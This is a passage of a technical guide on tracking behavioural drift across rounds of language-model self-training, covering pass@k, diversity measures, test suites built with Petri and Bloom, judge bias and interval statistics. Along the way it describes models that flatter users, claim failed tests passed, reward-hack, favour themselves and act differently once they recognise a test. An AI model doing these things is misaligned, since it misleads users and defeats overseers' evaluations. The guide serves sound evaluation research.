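When k is large, a model can get a problem right by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples per AIME problem. To check for guessing, they removed 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the curves kept a similar pattern. They also read the correct responses to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, and found at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the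 trained model's. The curves followed the same pattern on coding benchmarks, which are stronger evidence because a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Others disagree. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a two-stage account of how the boundary of a model's reasoning ability shrinks and expands.

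*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks the problems a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so overall pass@256 did not rise. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's.

Some problems would switch between solved and unsolved even without training. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of samples, a batch of 256 samples has a 23% chance of including a correct answer, so the problem can go unsolved in one batch and be solved in the next. Chance could also explain why Yue and colleagues' trained model no longer solved some of the four AIME problems it lost. Resampling the base model shows how many gains and losses to expect by chance. In a self-training loop, researchers should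 therefore record which problems the model gained and lost in each round, as well as the average score.

### Similar curves with different diversity

Pass@k depends only on the probability of a correct response. If two models each solve a problem half the time, they have the same curve for that problem even if one always uses the same method and the other uses ten. The curve also stays the same if a model's wrong answers converge on a single mistake.

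Rath and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems. Their two main methods were GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model generates eight responses to a problem and then imitates the shortest correct one. They also ran a version of rejection sampling with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They ran each method for 187 steps with three training seeds, and the final test used 32 samples on each of 100 unseen problems. The first three rows of the table give changes during training, and the others give final scores.

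| Measure | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling with KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Entropy of final answers (nats) | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| Different answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Pass@1 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Pass@8 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| Pass@32 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.969 |

All three diversity measures rose in every rejection-sampling run and fell in every GRPO run. Pass@1 was clearly higher for GRPO, but pass@8 and pass@32 did not differ detectably between the methods.

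Much of the difference in answer counts comes from accuracy. GSM8K problems have only one correct answer, so a model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives fewer different answers. Rath and colleagues checked this by taking four wrong answers per problem wherever a model had given at least that many. On average, 87% of these answers were distinct for GRPO, compared with 89% to 90% for rejection sampling, a much smaller gap than in the answer counts.

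Among correct responses alone, the distinct-3 score was 0.436 for GRPO and about 0.51 for both forms of rejection sampling, a gap of 15%. Cutting every response to at most 157 words left a gap of 14%, so differences in length explain little of it. GRPO also had more correct responses per problem, about 20 compared with 18, which could explain some of the remaining gap because pooling more text lowers distinct-3. These checks used only two seeds because a logging error had overwritten the responses from the third.

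The similar results at pass@8 and pass@32 do not prove that the methods are equally good at larger k. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.02 to 0.03, and the measured gaps were between 0.005 and 0.020. All the models also solved about 97% of the problems within 32 attempts, which left little room for a difference.

To test whether this ceiling explained the result, Rath and colleagues used 100 harder problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, on which pass@16 stayed below 0.67. GRPO was ahead of rejection sampling at k = 1 and 2, but the difference was no longer statistically significant from k = 4 onward. The ceiling is therefore not the only reason the methods become hard to tell apart.

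The results on the harder problems also show why each curve needs to be compared with round 0. The untrained model scored higher than both GRPO and rejection sampling at every k, so GRPO's lead over rejection sampling on pass@1 was not a gain from training. Rejection sampling scored 3 to 3.5 points below the untrained model at k = 1, 2 and 4. GRPO scored 0.7 points below it at k = 1 and 3.7 points below at k = 16, although neither difference was statistically significant. On GSM8K, however, GRPO improved pass@1 by about 5 points over the starting model.

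The rise in diversity that Rath and colleagues found under rejection sampling seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues, who saw diversity fall when models imitated their own correct responses. Different sampling settings may explain this. Wu and colleagues generated training data at temperature 0.75 and top-p 0.95, which makes likely responses even more likely, while Rath and colleagues used temperature 1 without truncation. The studies also differed in models, filters and number of rounds, so only a direct comparison could show whether the sampling settings were responsible.

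### Counting different correct solutions

Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, propose a measure called Unique Correct Count, or UCC@k, which takes account of variety among correct responses. You draw n responses, discard the incorrect ones and group the rest by similarity. If group j contains sⱼ responses, then

UCC@k = Σ [1 − C(n − sⱼ, k) / C(n, k)],

where the sum runs over the groups. Each term is the pass@k estimator applied to a single group, so the total is the expected number of different correct solutions among k samples.

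Suppose 16 of 32 responses are correct. Pass@8 is 0.999 no matter how those 16 are grouped. UCC@8 is also 0.999 if they all belong to one group, but it is 2.8 if they form four groups of four, because each group contributes the 0.70 calculated earlier.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and with GPG, another reinforcement-learning method. On MATH-500, the two resulting models had nearly the same pass@1 (70.0% and 69.0%) and pass@256 (90.0% and 90.4%), but very different UCC@256 scores (16 and 73).

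A score of 73 probably overstates the number of distinct solutions. The model gave about 177 correct responses per problem. Lee and colleagues grouped them by the words they contained, with more weight on unusual words, so two responses that use the same method in different words can end up in separate groups. UCC@k is only as meaningful as the grouping method, which needs to stay the same in every round. Lee and colleagues warn that at k = 8 or 16 the score mostly reflects correctness, so they focus on k of 32 or more.

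### Minority coverage at k

The pass@k formula also works for behaviours if you replace "correct" with a behaviour label. This is a constructed use of the formula, not an established benchmark. If a minority behaviour has probability q on a prompt, its minority coverage at k is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ,

the probability that it appears at least once in k samples. The unbiased estimator stays the same, with c now counting the responses that have the label. With 32 samples, coverage is 97% for a behaviour with probability 10%, about 27% for one with probability 1%, and 3% for one with probability 0.1%.

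The larger k is, the rarer a behaviour must become before coverage falls noticeably. Coverage is 50% when the behaviour's probability q is about 0.69/k, which is roughly 8% for k = 8, 2% for k = 32 and 0.3% for k = 256. The next table uses the earlier example in which each round squares the odds of the favoured behaviour, starting from a probability of 0.60.

| Round | Probability of minority behaviour | Coverage at 8 | Coverage at 32 | Coverage at 256 |
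|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 76% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 26% | 71% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.15% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 32% |

Coverage at 8 has already fallen by round 2, but coverage at 256 stays near 100% until round 4. Coverage therefore drops at small k when a behaviour becomes uncommon, but at large k only once it has almost disappeared. The estimator needs at least k samples per prompt, so measuring coverage at 256 on 200 anchor prompts takes at least 51,200 responses per round.

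One sensible choice of k is the number of responses per prompt that the loop generates for training. If the loop generates 32, coverage at k = 32 is the chance that the behaviour appears in the next round's data for that prompt before filtering. This holds only if the measurement uses the same decoding settings as the loop. Otherwise, estimating that chance requires a second measurement at the loop's settings.

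For a single prompt, coverage is another way of expressing q, but averaging it over prompts adds information. If a behaviour has probability 5% on every prompt, its average coverage at k = 32 is 81%. If it has probability 50% on a tenth of the prompts and never occurs on the rest, its average probability is still 5%, but its average coverage is only 10%.

Labelling errors inflate coverage just as lucky guesses inflate pass@k. If a judge wrongly applies a label to 1% of responses, measured coverage will be about 27% at 32 samples and 92% at 256, even after the behaviour has disappeared. When a behaviour becomes rare, every response that the judge assigns to it is therefore worth reading.

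With more than two behaviours, you can add up the coverage for each one. As with UCC@k, the total is the expected number of different behaviours in k samples. A fall in this number isn't necessarily harmful, since the lost behaviour might be an insult or a false claim.

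## Building a behavioural test suite to rerun each round

You need labelled responses to a fixed set of prompts to calculate category entropy and minority coverage. A behavioural test suite provides these by running a list of behaviours, a set of anchor prompts and a scoring rule on every checkpoint. Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom can do much of this, but some of their default settings are better suited to comparing finished models than to tracking one model through self-training.

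### From a disposition to labels

A judge needs a description of what to look for to apply a word like "sycophancy" consistently. Bloom generates tests for any behaviour a user describes. *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' guide to the newer version of Bloom, advises users to describe what an evaluator would see in a transcript, when that counts as the behaviour, and what forms the behaviour can take. The table gives one possible test for each of four dispositions.

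| Disposition | Situation | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A user gives a wrong answer and asks if it is right | Corrects it, agrees, avoids the question |
| Refusal | A user makes an odd request that is probably harmless | Complies, complies in part, refuses, asks for clarification |
| Risk-taking | A user must choose between a safe investment and a gamble | Recommends the safe option, recommends the gamble, recommends neither |
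| Deception | The model's code has failed a test, and the user asks how the test went | Reports the failure, claims success, leaves the failure out |

Every list also needs "incoherent" and "other", because self-training can degrade a model until its responses fit none of the intended categories.

A yes-or-no label can hide an important change in behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour themselves when asked to judge between options. Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often when it could reason for longer, because it increasingly noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose the other options more evenly. A label that recorded only whether the model favoured itself would miss this new behaviour.

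Deception is the hardest of the four to label, because a false statement may be a mistake. The test should put the truth in the model's context, as with the failed code test above. The tester can then ask for the same fact in a control prompt that gives the model no reason to hide it. If the model gets it wrong there too, the false statement is probably an error.

### Choosing prompts

A prompt on which the model already behaves the same way every time can't show further sharpening, so most prompts in the suite should get mixed behaviour from the model at round 0. Finding them means writing several hundred candidates, sampling each at least ten times, and keeping those on which a behaviour appears in, say, 30% to 70% of the responses.

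The samples used for this selection can't also serve as the baseline. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate prompts have a true probability of 0.9 and the other 100 have a probability of 0.5. With ten samples each, about 89 of the prompts at 0.5 land between 30% and 70%, and so do about 63 of the prompts at 0.9, by chance. Among the selected prompts, the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.23 when calculated from the selection samples, but ten new samples per prompt from the same model would give about 0.17. This drop would look like sharpening even though no training has taken place. Measuring round 0 again with new samples, after choosing the prompts, avoids this error.

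The suite should also include a few prompts on which the model shows the behaviour close to 0% or 100% of the time. These can reveal a behaviour that appears where the model never showed it before, or one that starts to weaken.

Paraphrases show whether a change in behaviour depends on exact wording. Bloom can generate variations of a scenario, so five scenarios with two variations each give 15 tests, counting the originals. Its "noise" variation changes a minor detail such as the user's name, while "emotional pressure" adds urgency or strong feeling. Emotional pressure gives the model a new reason to agree with the user, so those results belong in a separate group. Results for paraphrases of the same situation tend to change together, so ten situations with five wordings each provide less evidence than fifty different situations.

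A neutral prompt leaves out whatever is supposed to trigger the behaviour. For sycophancy, it is the same question without the user's opinion. If the model gives the wrong answer more often on both versions, it has probably lost knowledge. If wrong answers increase only when the user suggests them, the model has become more sycophantic.

Held-out situations test whether the tendency has spread beyond the subjects used in training. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own responses to questions about practical decisions, work, health and life. A question about quitting a job is close to that training data even if its wording is new, so a request to review a colleague's code is a better test of spread.

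### Forced choices, open answers and multi-turn tasks

A test's format affects what it can detect and the resources needed to run it. The table compares three formats for an assumed suite of moderate size, with 200 forced-choice prompts with the options in both orders, 200 open prompts with 32 responses each, and 50 multi-turn scenarios that each run five times for up to 15 turns.

| Format | Work per round | Sensitivity | Typical failure |
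|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, using token probabilities | 400 short model calls | Detects very small changes, even near 0 or 1 | The choice doesn't match what the model does in open answers |
| Open answers with a judge | 6,400 responses and 6,400 judgements | Detects moderate changes on one prompt and smaller ones on average | The judge mislabels responses |
| Multi-turn tasks | Up to 3,750 model turns, as many auditor turns, and 250 transcripts to judge | Detects only large changes in a scenario | The auditor fails to bring out the behaviour |

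In a forced choice, the prompt lists two options as A and B, and you read the probability of each letter from the model. The probability of the behaviour is its letter's probability divided by the sum of both. Models may favour whichever option comes first, so each prompt should run in both orders and the two results should be averaged. If the cautious option gets 0.9 when listed first and 0.5 when listed second, the average is 0.7. Recording the combined probability of the two letters also helps. If it is only 0.3, the model would usually have written something other than A or B, so the result describes a minority of its responses.

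A forced-choice test can distinguish a choice probability of 0.999 from 0.9999 without thousands of samples. But a model that always picks the cautious option may still encourage a gamble when it writes freely. Running the same situations in both formats at round 0 and again a few rounds later shows whether the forced-choice results still track free-form behaviour. If the model reasons before answering, you have to sample the reasoning first, so forced choice saves much less sampling.

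Behaviours that involve actions, such as hiding a failed test, require multi-turn tasks, in which another language model, the auditor, plays the user and often simulates tool results. The choice of auditor can determine whether a trait shows up at all. Gupta and colleagues tested models instructed to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. On a 10-point scale, these models scored about 6 points above an ordinary model with other auditors, but only about 1 point above it with GPT-5 as auditor.

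A suite should also use the same turn limit in every round, because the length of a conversation affects how often a behaviour appears. Bloom's auditor continues until the behaviour appears or it reaches the turn limit. If a behaviour had an independent 40% chance of appearing on each of five turns, it would appear in 92% of conversations. Doubling the chance to 80% would raise that figure only to 99.97%, so a large change in the model would barely change the result. Real turns aren't independent, and Gupta and colleagues found that self-preference tended to appear less in longer conversations, because the model had a chance to retract a biased answer.

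Forced-choice and open tests take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. Multi-turn tests take more, so they can run at round 0 and every few rounds after that, or whenever the results of a forced-choice or open test change.

### Designing the judge

A judge can assign a category, which is easier to check, or a numerical score, which shows the strength of a behaviour in more detail. Recording both lets you compute category entropy and still notice gradual changes within a category.

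Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each response from 1 to 100 for the strength of a trait and, separately, for coherence. They averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. This average uses more of the judge's output than a single sampled score, but it can hide uncertainty. A judge that gives equal probability to 20 and 100 gets the same average as one that puts all its probability on 60. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if, in the fourth cycle or later, its average score was at least 15 points higher than in the initial trained model. They chose 15 points to stay above the judge's run-to-run noise.

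A judge model's scores also need checking against human scores. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75). Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often on very low and very high scores. A suite designed around divided behaviour will produce many borderline responses, so the human-labelled set should include more of them than a random sample would. The next section covers how to correct a measured rate for judge errors.

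Scoring each response several times separates the judge's inconsistency from the model's. When Gupta and colleagues had several models score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did. An inconsistent judge can give identical responses different scores, which makes the model look more varied than it is.

The judge should not know which round a response comes from. Mixing responses from all rounds before scoring prevents the judge's expectations about later rounds from affecting the scores.

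### Why a mean score isn't enough

An average score of 60 out of 100 is consistent with very different models. Every response may score 60, or 60% may score 100 while the rest score 0. The second case can itself arise in two ways:

| Pattern | Mean | Standard deviation within a prompt | Standard deviation between prompt averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response scores 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| On every prompt, 60% of responses score 100 and 40% score 0 | 60 | 49 | 0 |
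| On 60% of prompts every response scores 100, and on the rest every response scores 0 | 60 | 0 | 49 |

A histogram of all the scores separates the first pattern from the other two, but the second and third have identical histograms. A move from the second pattern to the third is complete polarisation between prompts, and it is visible only in the separate score distributions for each prompt.

Average scores near the middle of the scale seem to come from mixed behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, and scores varied most in scenarios with averages near the middle and little in those with very high or very low averages. In the scenarios that varied most, small differences in the conversation could push the score up or down. Some of the variation comes from the auditor, which writes different messages each time, rather than from the model under test.

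Thresholds can also make a small change in scores look large. Bloom's main statistic, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. If every conversation scores 6, the rate is 0%, and if every score then rises by one point, the rate becomes 100%. The newer version's scoring guide groups scores as 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10, so a 7 is in the same group as a 5 or 6, even though it counts as a clear case under the original threshold.

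Each response should be saved with its raw score, the judge's reason and its prompt group (divided, paraphrase, neutral or held-out). Researchers can then recalculate averages and rates from these records and still see the distribution of scores, which can't be recovered from an average.

### Petri and Bloom

Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly. An auditor converses with the model under test, called the target, based on a short scenario description called a seed. A judge then reads the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge scores each dimension, such as sycophancy, from 1 to 10 with a written justification, and can cite numbered messages as evidence. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions. A full run allows up to 30 turns per seed and typically takes a few hours.

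Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has since released a third version, which separates the auditor from the target so users can adjust each independently. Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. The journalist Sean Mitchell (2026) dates the handover and the new version to May 2026 in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

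Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation when the target resists and try something else. Rewinding helps show whether a behaviour is possible at all, but it can inflate estimates of how often the behaviour occurs because it gives the auditor extra attempts. Bloom is the better starting point for a suite that follows one disposition, and its newer version, which runs on Petri, turns rewinding off by default.

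The original Bloom works in four stages. A model first analyses the description of the behaviour, then writes scenarios that might bring it out. An auditor runs the scenarios, and a judge scores the transcripts. To test the method, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the model without instructions promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

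The original version of Bloom writes new scenarios on each run unless the user sets up fixed single-turn prompts, so a difference between two rounds could come from the scenarios rather than the model. The newer version saves scenarios as text files, which users can edit and rerun unchanged. For a self-training loop, the scenarios should be generated once, checked by hand and reused in every round. The auditor's messages will still vary, so each scenario needs repeated runs. The software averages these runs by default, which hides the variation that sharpening removes.

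Auditor settings also need to stay fixed. In the self-preference tests, the ranking of the four target models changed when the evaluating model's amount of reasoning changed. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 when conversation length changed.

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends checking for failed audits and dropping or rerunning them, which makes sense if the auditor made a mistake. In self-training, though, a conversation may get stuck in a loop because the target has begun to repeat itself. Dropping such conversations would make a degrading model look better than it is, so it is better to report how many failed in every round and read a sample to find the cause.

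### What developers report about tests during training

Developers have published more about comparisons between finished models than about repeated tests on checkpoints. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also runs a larger audit of its own. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, describes this audit as 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model did better on this audit than Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. All four are separate released models, not checkpoints from one training run.

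One of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, has a section titled "Monitoring of behavior during training". The section comes under reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in unintended ways, and is separate from the automated audit. Monitoring during training can mean reviewing training transcripts, but these come from whatever tasks the model is working on at the time, so they don't replace rerunning fixed prompts on saved checkpoints.

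An audit with about two sessions per scenario can't estimate p, the probability of a behaviour in any one scenario, but it could still measure average sharpening across scenarios. If both sessions use the same settings, the share of scenarios in which they receive different labels is an unbiased estimate of the average of 2p(1 − p), which falls as p approaches 0 or 1. A developer that ran such an audit on several checkpoints could track this share without running extra sessions.

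### Judge bias and leaked prompts

A biased judge can distort comparisons between rounds even if every round uses the same judge and scoring guide. Suppose a judge recognises blunt flattery but misses polite agreement with false claims. If training makes the model's sycophancy more polite, its sycophancy score will fall even if it agrees with users just as often.

A judge from the same family as the model is a particular concern because it may share the model's preferences. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of whether Claude models give better scores to transcripts that carry Claude's name. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The test measures only the effect of the label, so a judge that ignores the label could still prefer the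 style or reasoning of its own family.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that revising an evaluator on the outputs it previously selected can reinforce its blind spots. The same danger arises if one judge both filters the training data and measures the result, because training then favours whatever that judge overlooks. The measuring judge should be a different model, preferably from another developer. Running a second judge on part of the suite in every round can show whether the two increasingly disagree.

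Evaluations can also leak into the training sets of new models, as Anthropic notes. In self-training this can happen more directly, for instance if someone adds the anchor prompts to the pool that generates training data, or if the model writes its own training prompts and produces near-copies. Searching each round's data for long word sequences from the suite catches exact copies but not paraphrases. A further check is to write new scenarios from the same behaviour description and run them on round 0 and the latest checkpoint. If only the old prompts show a change, leakage is a likely cause.

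The suite can influence training even if none of its prompts leak into the training data, because a team that keeps adjusting its filter until the scores look good is fitting the training loop to those prompts. Keeping a few dozen prompts unused until the final comparison guards against this.

### When models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with a real user. Gupta and colleagues found that four of 16 models (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4) repeatedly showed signs of recognising tests across four behaviours. They counted spontaneous remarks, often in the model's reasoning, so they would have missed a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

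A model's ability to recognise tests distorts comparisons between rounds most when it changes during training. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 60% of conversations it takes to be real and 10% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of tests at round 0 and 50% in a later round, measured sycophancy falls from 55% to 35%, although its behaviour with real users hasn't changed. Removing the conversations in which the model says it is being tested helps only partly. If it says so in half of the tests it recognises, measured sycophancy in the remaining conversations still falls from 57% to 43%.

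More realistic tests reduce the problem without eliminating it. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote the seeds to remove implausible details and added a classifier that checked the auditor's messages and requested rewrites of unrealistic ones before the target saw them. On Claude models, stated recognition of tests fell by a median of 21.7% with the rewritten seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both.

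Several models also took less unprompted action after these changes. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought this was probably because opportunities for misconduct now appeared later and among more mundane material, so some models missed them. Greater realism had therefore made the test less sensitive. Some cues can't be removed. For example, a scenario about misusing confidential information has to give the model confidential information. In a self-training loop, the realism settings should be fixed before round 0, and the judge should score recognition in every conversation so that the two rates can be compared across rounds.

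Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes Dish, an add-on for testing coding agents that runs the target inside the software that surrounds a deployed agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with its real instructions and tool definitions. The auditor still invents most of the tool results, so an implausible file or error message can reveal to the target that it is being tested. Updates to the agent software can also change its instructions, so a suite using Dish has to keep the same software version in every round.

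## Estimating probabilities close to 0 or 1

A behavioural test suite produces counts, such as 285 cautious responses out of 300. As a disposition sharpens, these counts approach zero or the maximum, where ordinary averages and error bars work badly. A rise from 95% to 99.9% looks small on a chart, but exceptions fall from one response in 20 to one in 1,000.

### The log-odds scale

A rise from 95% to 99.9% is about the same size in percentage points as a rise from 50% to 55%, but the first cuts exceptions fiftyfold and the second cuts them by a tenth. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), reflect this difference, rising from 2.94 to 6.91 in the first case and from 0 to 0.20 in the second.

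Plotting log-odds against rounds can also help identify which of the idealised update rules described earlier a loop resembles. The curve steepens under repeated squaring, is a straight line under exact majority-vote updates from the current model, and levels off under small gradient steps. On a percentage scale, all three flatten just below 100% and look much the same.

Estimated log-odds are infinite when a behavior occurs in all or none of the samples. The usual fix is to add half a count to each outcome, which gives ln((x + 0.5)/(n − x + 0.5)) for x occurrences in n samples. This formula gives 4.17 for 32 out of 32 and 6.40 for 300 out of 300. These values reflect the number of samples more than the model, so each needs an uncertainty interval.

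### Intervals and the rule of three

The textbook 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share. For 98 out of 100 it runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, which is impossible, and for 100 out of 100 it has no width at all. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations instead. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

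For 98 successes in 100 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.8%. It is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true probability is.

If none of n responses is an exception, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the exception rate at about 3/n. This is because a model with exception rate q produces n responses without an exception with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. With no exceptions, 300 responses give a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. One exception in 3,000 responses raises the bound to 0.16%. These bounds are one-sided. The exact two-sided 95% interval for no exceptions in 300 responses extends to 1.2%.

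Unanimous responses to one prompt are weaker evidence than they seem. If all 32 responses show a behaviour, the model could still fail to show it 9% of the time. It takes 59 unanimous responses to show with 95% confidence that the behaviour's probability is above 0.95.

### Samples needed to detect a change

To compare two rounds at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power), the approximate number of independent samples in each round is

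n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Change | Percentage points | Change in log-odds | Samples in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 54% | 4.0 | 0.16 | 2,450 |
| 95% to 99% | 4.0 | 1.65 | 280 |
| 95% to 99.9% | 4.9 | 3.96 | 160 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.31 | 1,060 |

The last figure is optimistic, because 1,060 samples at 99.9% contain only about one exception and an exact test would need more.

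Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the smallest change a real test could detect. The test asked Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. Qwen gave the desired answer about 95% of the time when it reasoned first, and the test could detect changes of about 3 points. Llama gave the desired answer about 63% of the time, and the smallest change the test could detect was 8 to 11 points.

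That makes the test look most precise near certainty, but what it can detect there depends on the direction of change. Kaplan's reference version of Qwen scored 96.6%. A rise of 3 points would cut the exception rate from 3.4% to 0.4%, so the test could miss a large drop in exceptions while still detecting a modest fall in the desired behaviour.

### Variation within and between prompts

If a model shows a disposition in 90% of responses on average, it may show it 90% of the time on every prompt, or always on nine prompts in ten and never on the tenth. One response per prompt can't distinguish the two cases. With two responses per prompt, the labels disagree on 18% of prompts in the first case and on none in the second.

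Small samples make the variation between prompts look too large and the variation within prompts look too small. If every prompt has a true probability of 0.9 and is sampled ten times, the prompt averages have a variance of 0.009 from sampling noise alone. Within each prompt, p̂(1 − p̂) is too low on average, and multiplying it by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of responses per prompt, corrects this.

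A beta-binomial model treats each prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour as a draw from a beta distribution, and the number of times the behaviour appears on that prompt as a binomial count. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the beta distribution by its mean μ and concentration ν. The variance of p between prompts is then μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1), and the average within-prompt variance, p(1 − p), is μ(1 − μ)ν/(ν + 1). Self-training amplifies the behaviour if μ rises, and polarises the prompts if ν falls while μ stays the same, because their probabilities then spread towards 0 and 1.

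The fitted model also improves the estimate for each prompt. If the behaviour appears x times in n responses, the estimate is (μν + x)/(ν + n). With μ = 0.9 and ν = 8, ten out of ten gives 0.956. With ν = 0.5, the same count gives 0.995, because most prompts in that suite have probabilities close to 0 or 1. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it for evaluations that sample each item repeatedly. Each round needs its own fit, since values of μ and ν from round 0 would pull later estimates towards the earlier model. Comparing the fit with a histogram is also worthwhile, because a single beta distribution can't represent one group of prompts near 0.5 and another near 1.

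A related calculation estimates how many prompts have become near-deterministic. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own beta prior and computes the probability that p exceeds a threshold. With a uniform prior, if the behavior appears in 32 of 32 samples, the probability that p is above 0.95 is 82%. If it appears in 10 of 10, the probability is only 43%. Adding these probabilities over all prompts gives the expected number above the threshold.

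### Error bars for grouped responses

Suppose a model shows the behaviour in 90% of its responses to 200 prompts, with 32 responses per prompt. Treating all 6,400 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the model always shows the behaviour on some prompts and never on the rest, the correct standard error is 2.1 points, because the data contain only 200 independent observations.

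Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a larger population. With n prompts, the variance of the overall score is

(variance of p between prompts + average of p(1 − p) within prompts / K) / n.

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second term. Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature to get smaller error bars. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature 0 turns every value into 0 or 1 and triples the variance between prompts.

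Paraphrases of one situation also form a cluster. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for correlation within clusters, and on a reading benchmark with several questions per passage it was about three times as large as the ordinary standard error. Kaplan accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions, keeping all six wordings of each together.

When two rounds use the same prompts, Miller recommends taking the difference on each prompt and calculating the standard error of those differences. This removes much of the variation that both rounds share. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models, so a single analysis could include every checkpoint.

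Resampling fails when there are no exceptions, because every resample also has none. The rule of three still works, but the choice of n depends on whether the claim is about the tested prompts or new ones. If all 6,400 responses to the 200 prompts show the behaviour, the upper bound on the average exception rate for those prompts is 3/6,400, or about 0.05%. For new prompts from the same population, the safe bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, because a few untested prompts could produce exceptions every time.

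### Correcting for judge error

If a judge misses a behaviour in 1% of the responses that show it, the measured rate will be about 99% even for a model that shows the behaviour every time. The measured rate alone therefore can't support a claim that the true rate is 99.9%.

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of responses with the behaviour that it labels correctly, and c its specificity, the share of responses without the behaviour that it labels correctly. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate is m = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

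θ = (m + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

If the judge has sensitivity s = 0.99 and specificity c = 0.95, a measured rate of 98.5% gives a corrected rate of 99.5%. If s is actually 0.985, the corrected rate is 100%, and if s is 0.995, it is 98.9%. An uncertainty of half a percentage point either way in s therefore leaves the exception rate anywhere between 0 and 1.1%. Estimating a sensitivity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human-labelled responses.

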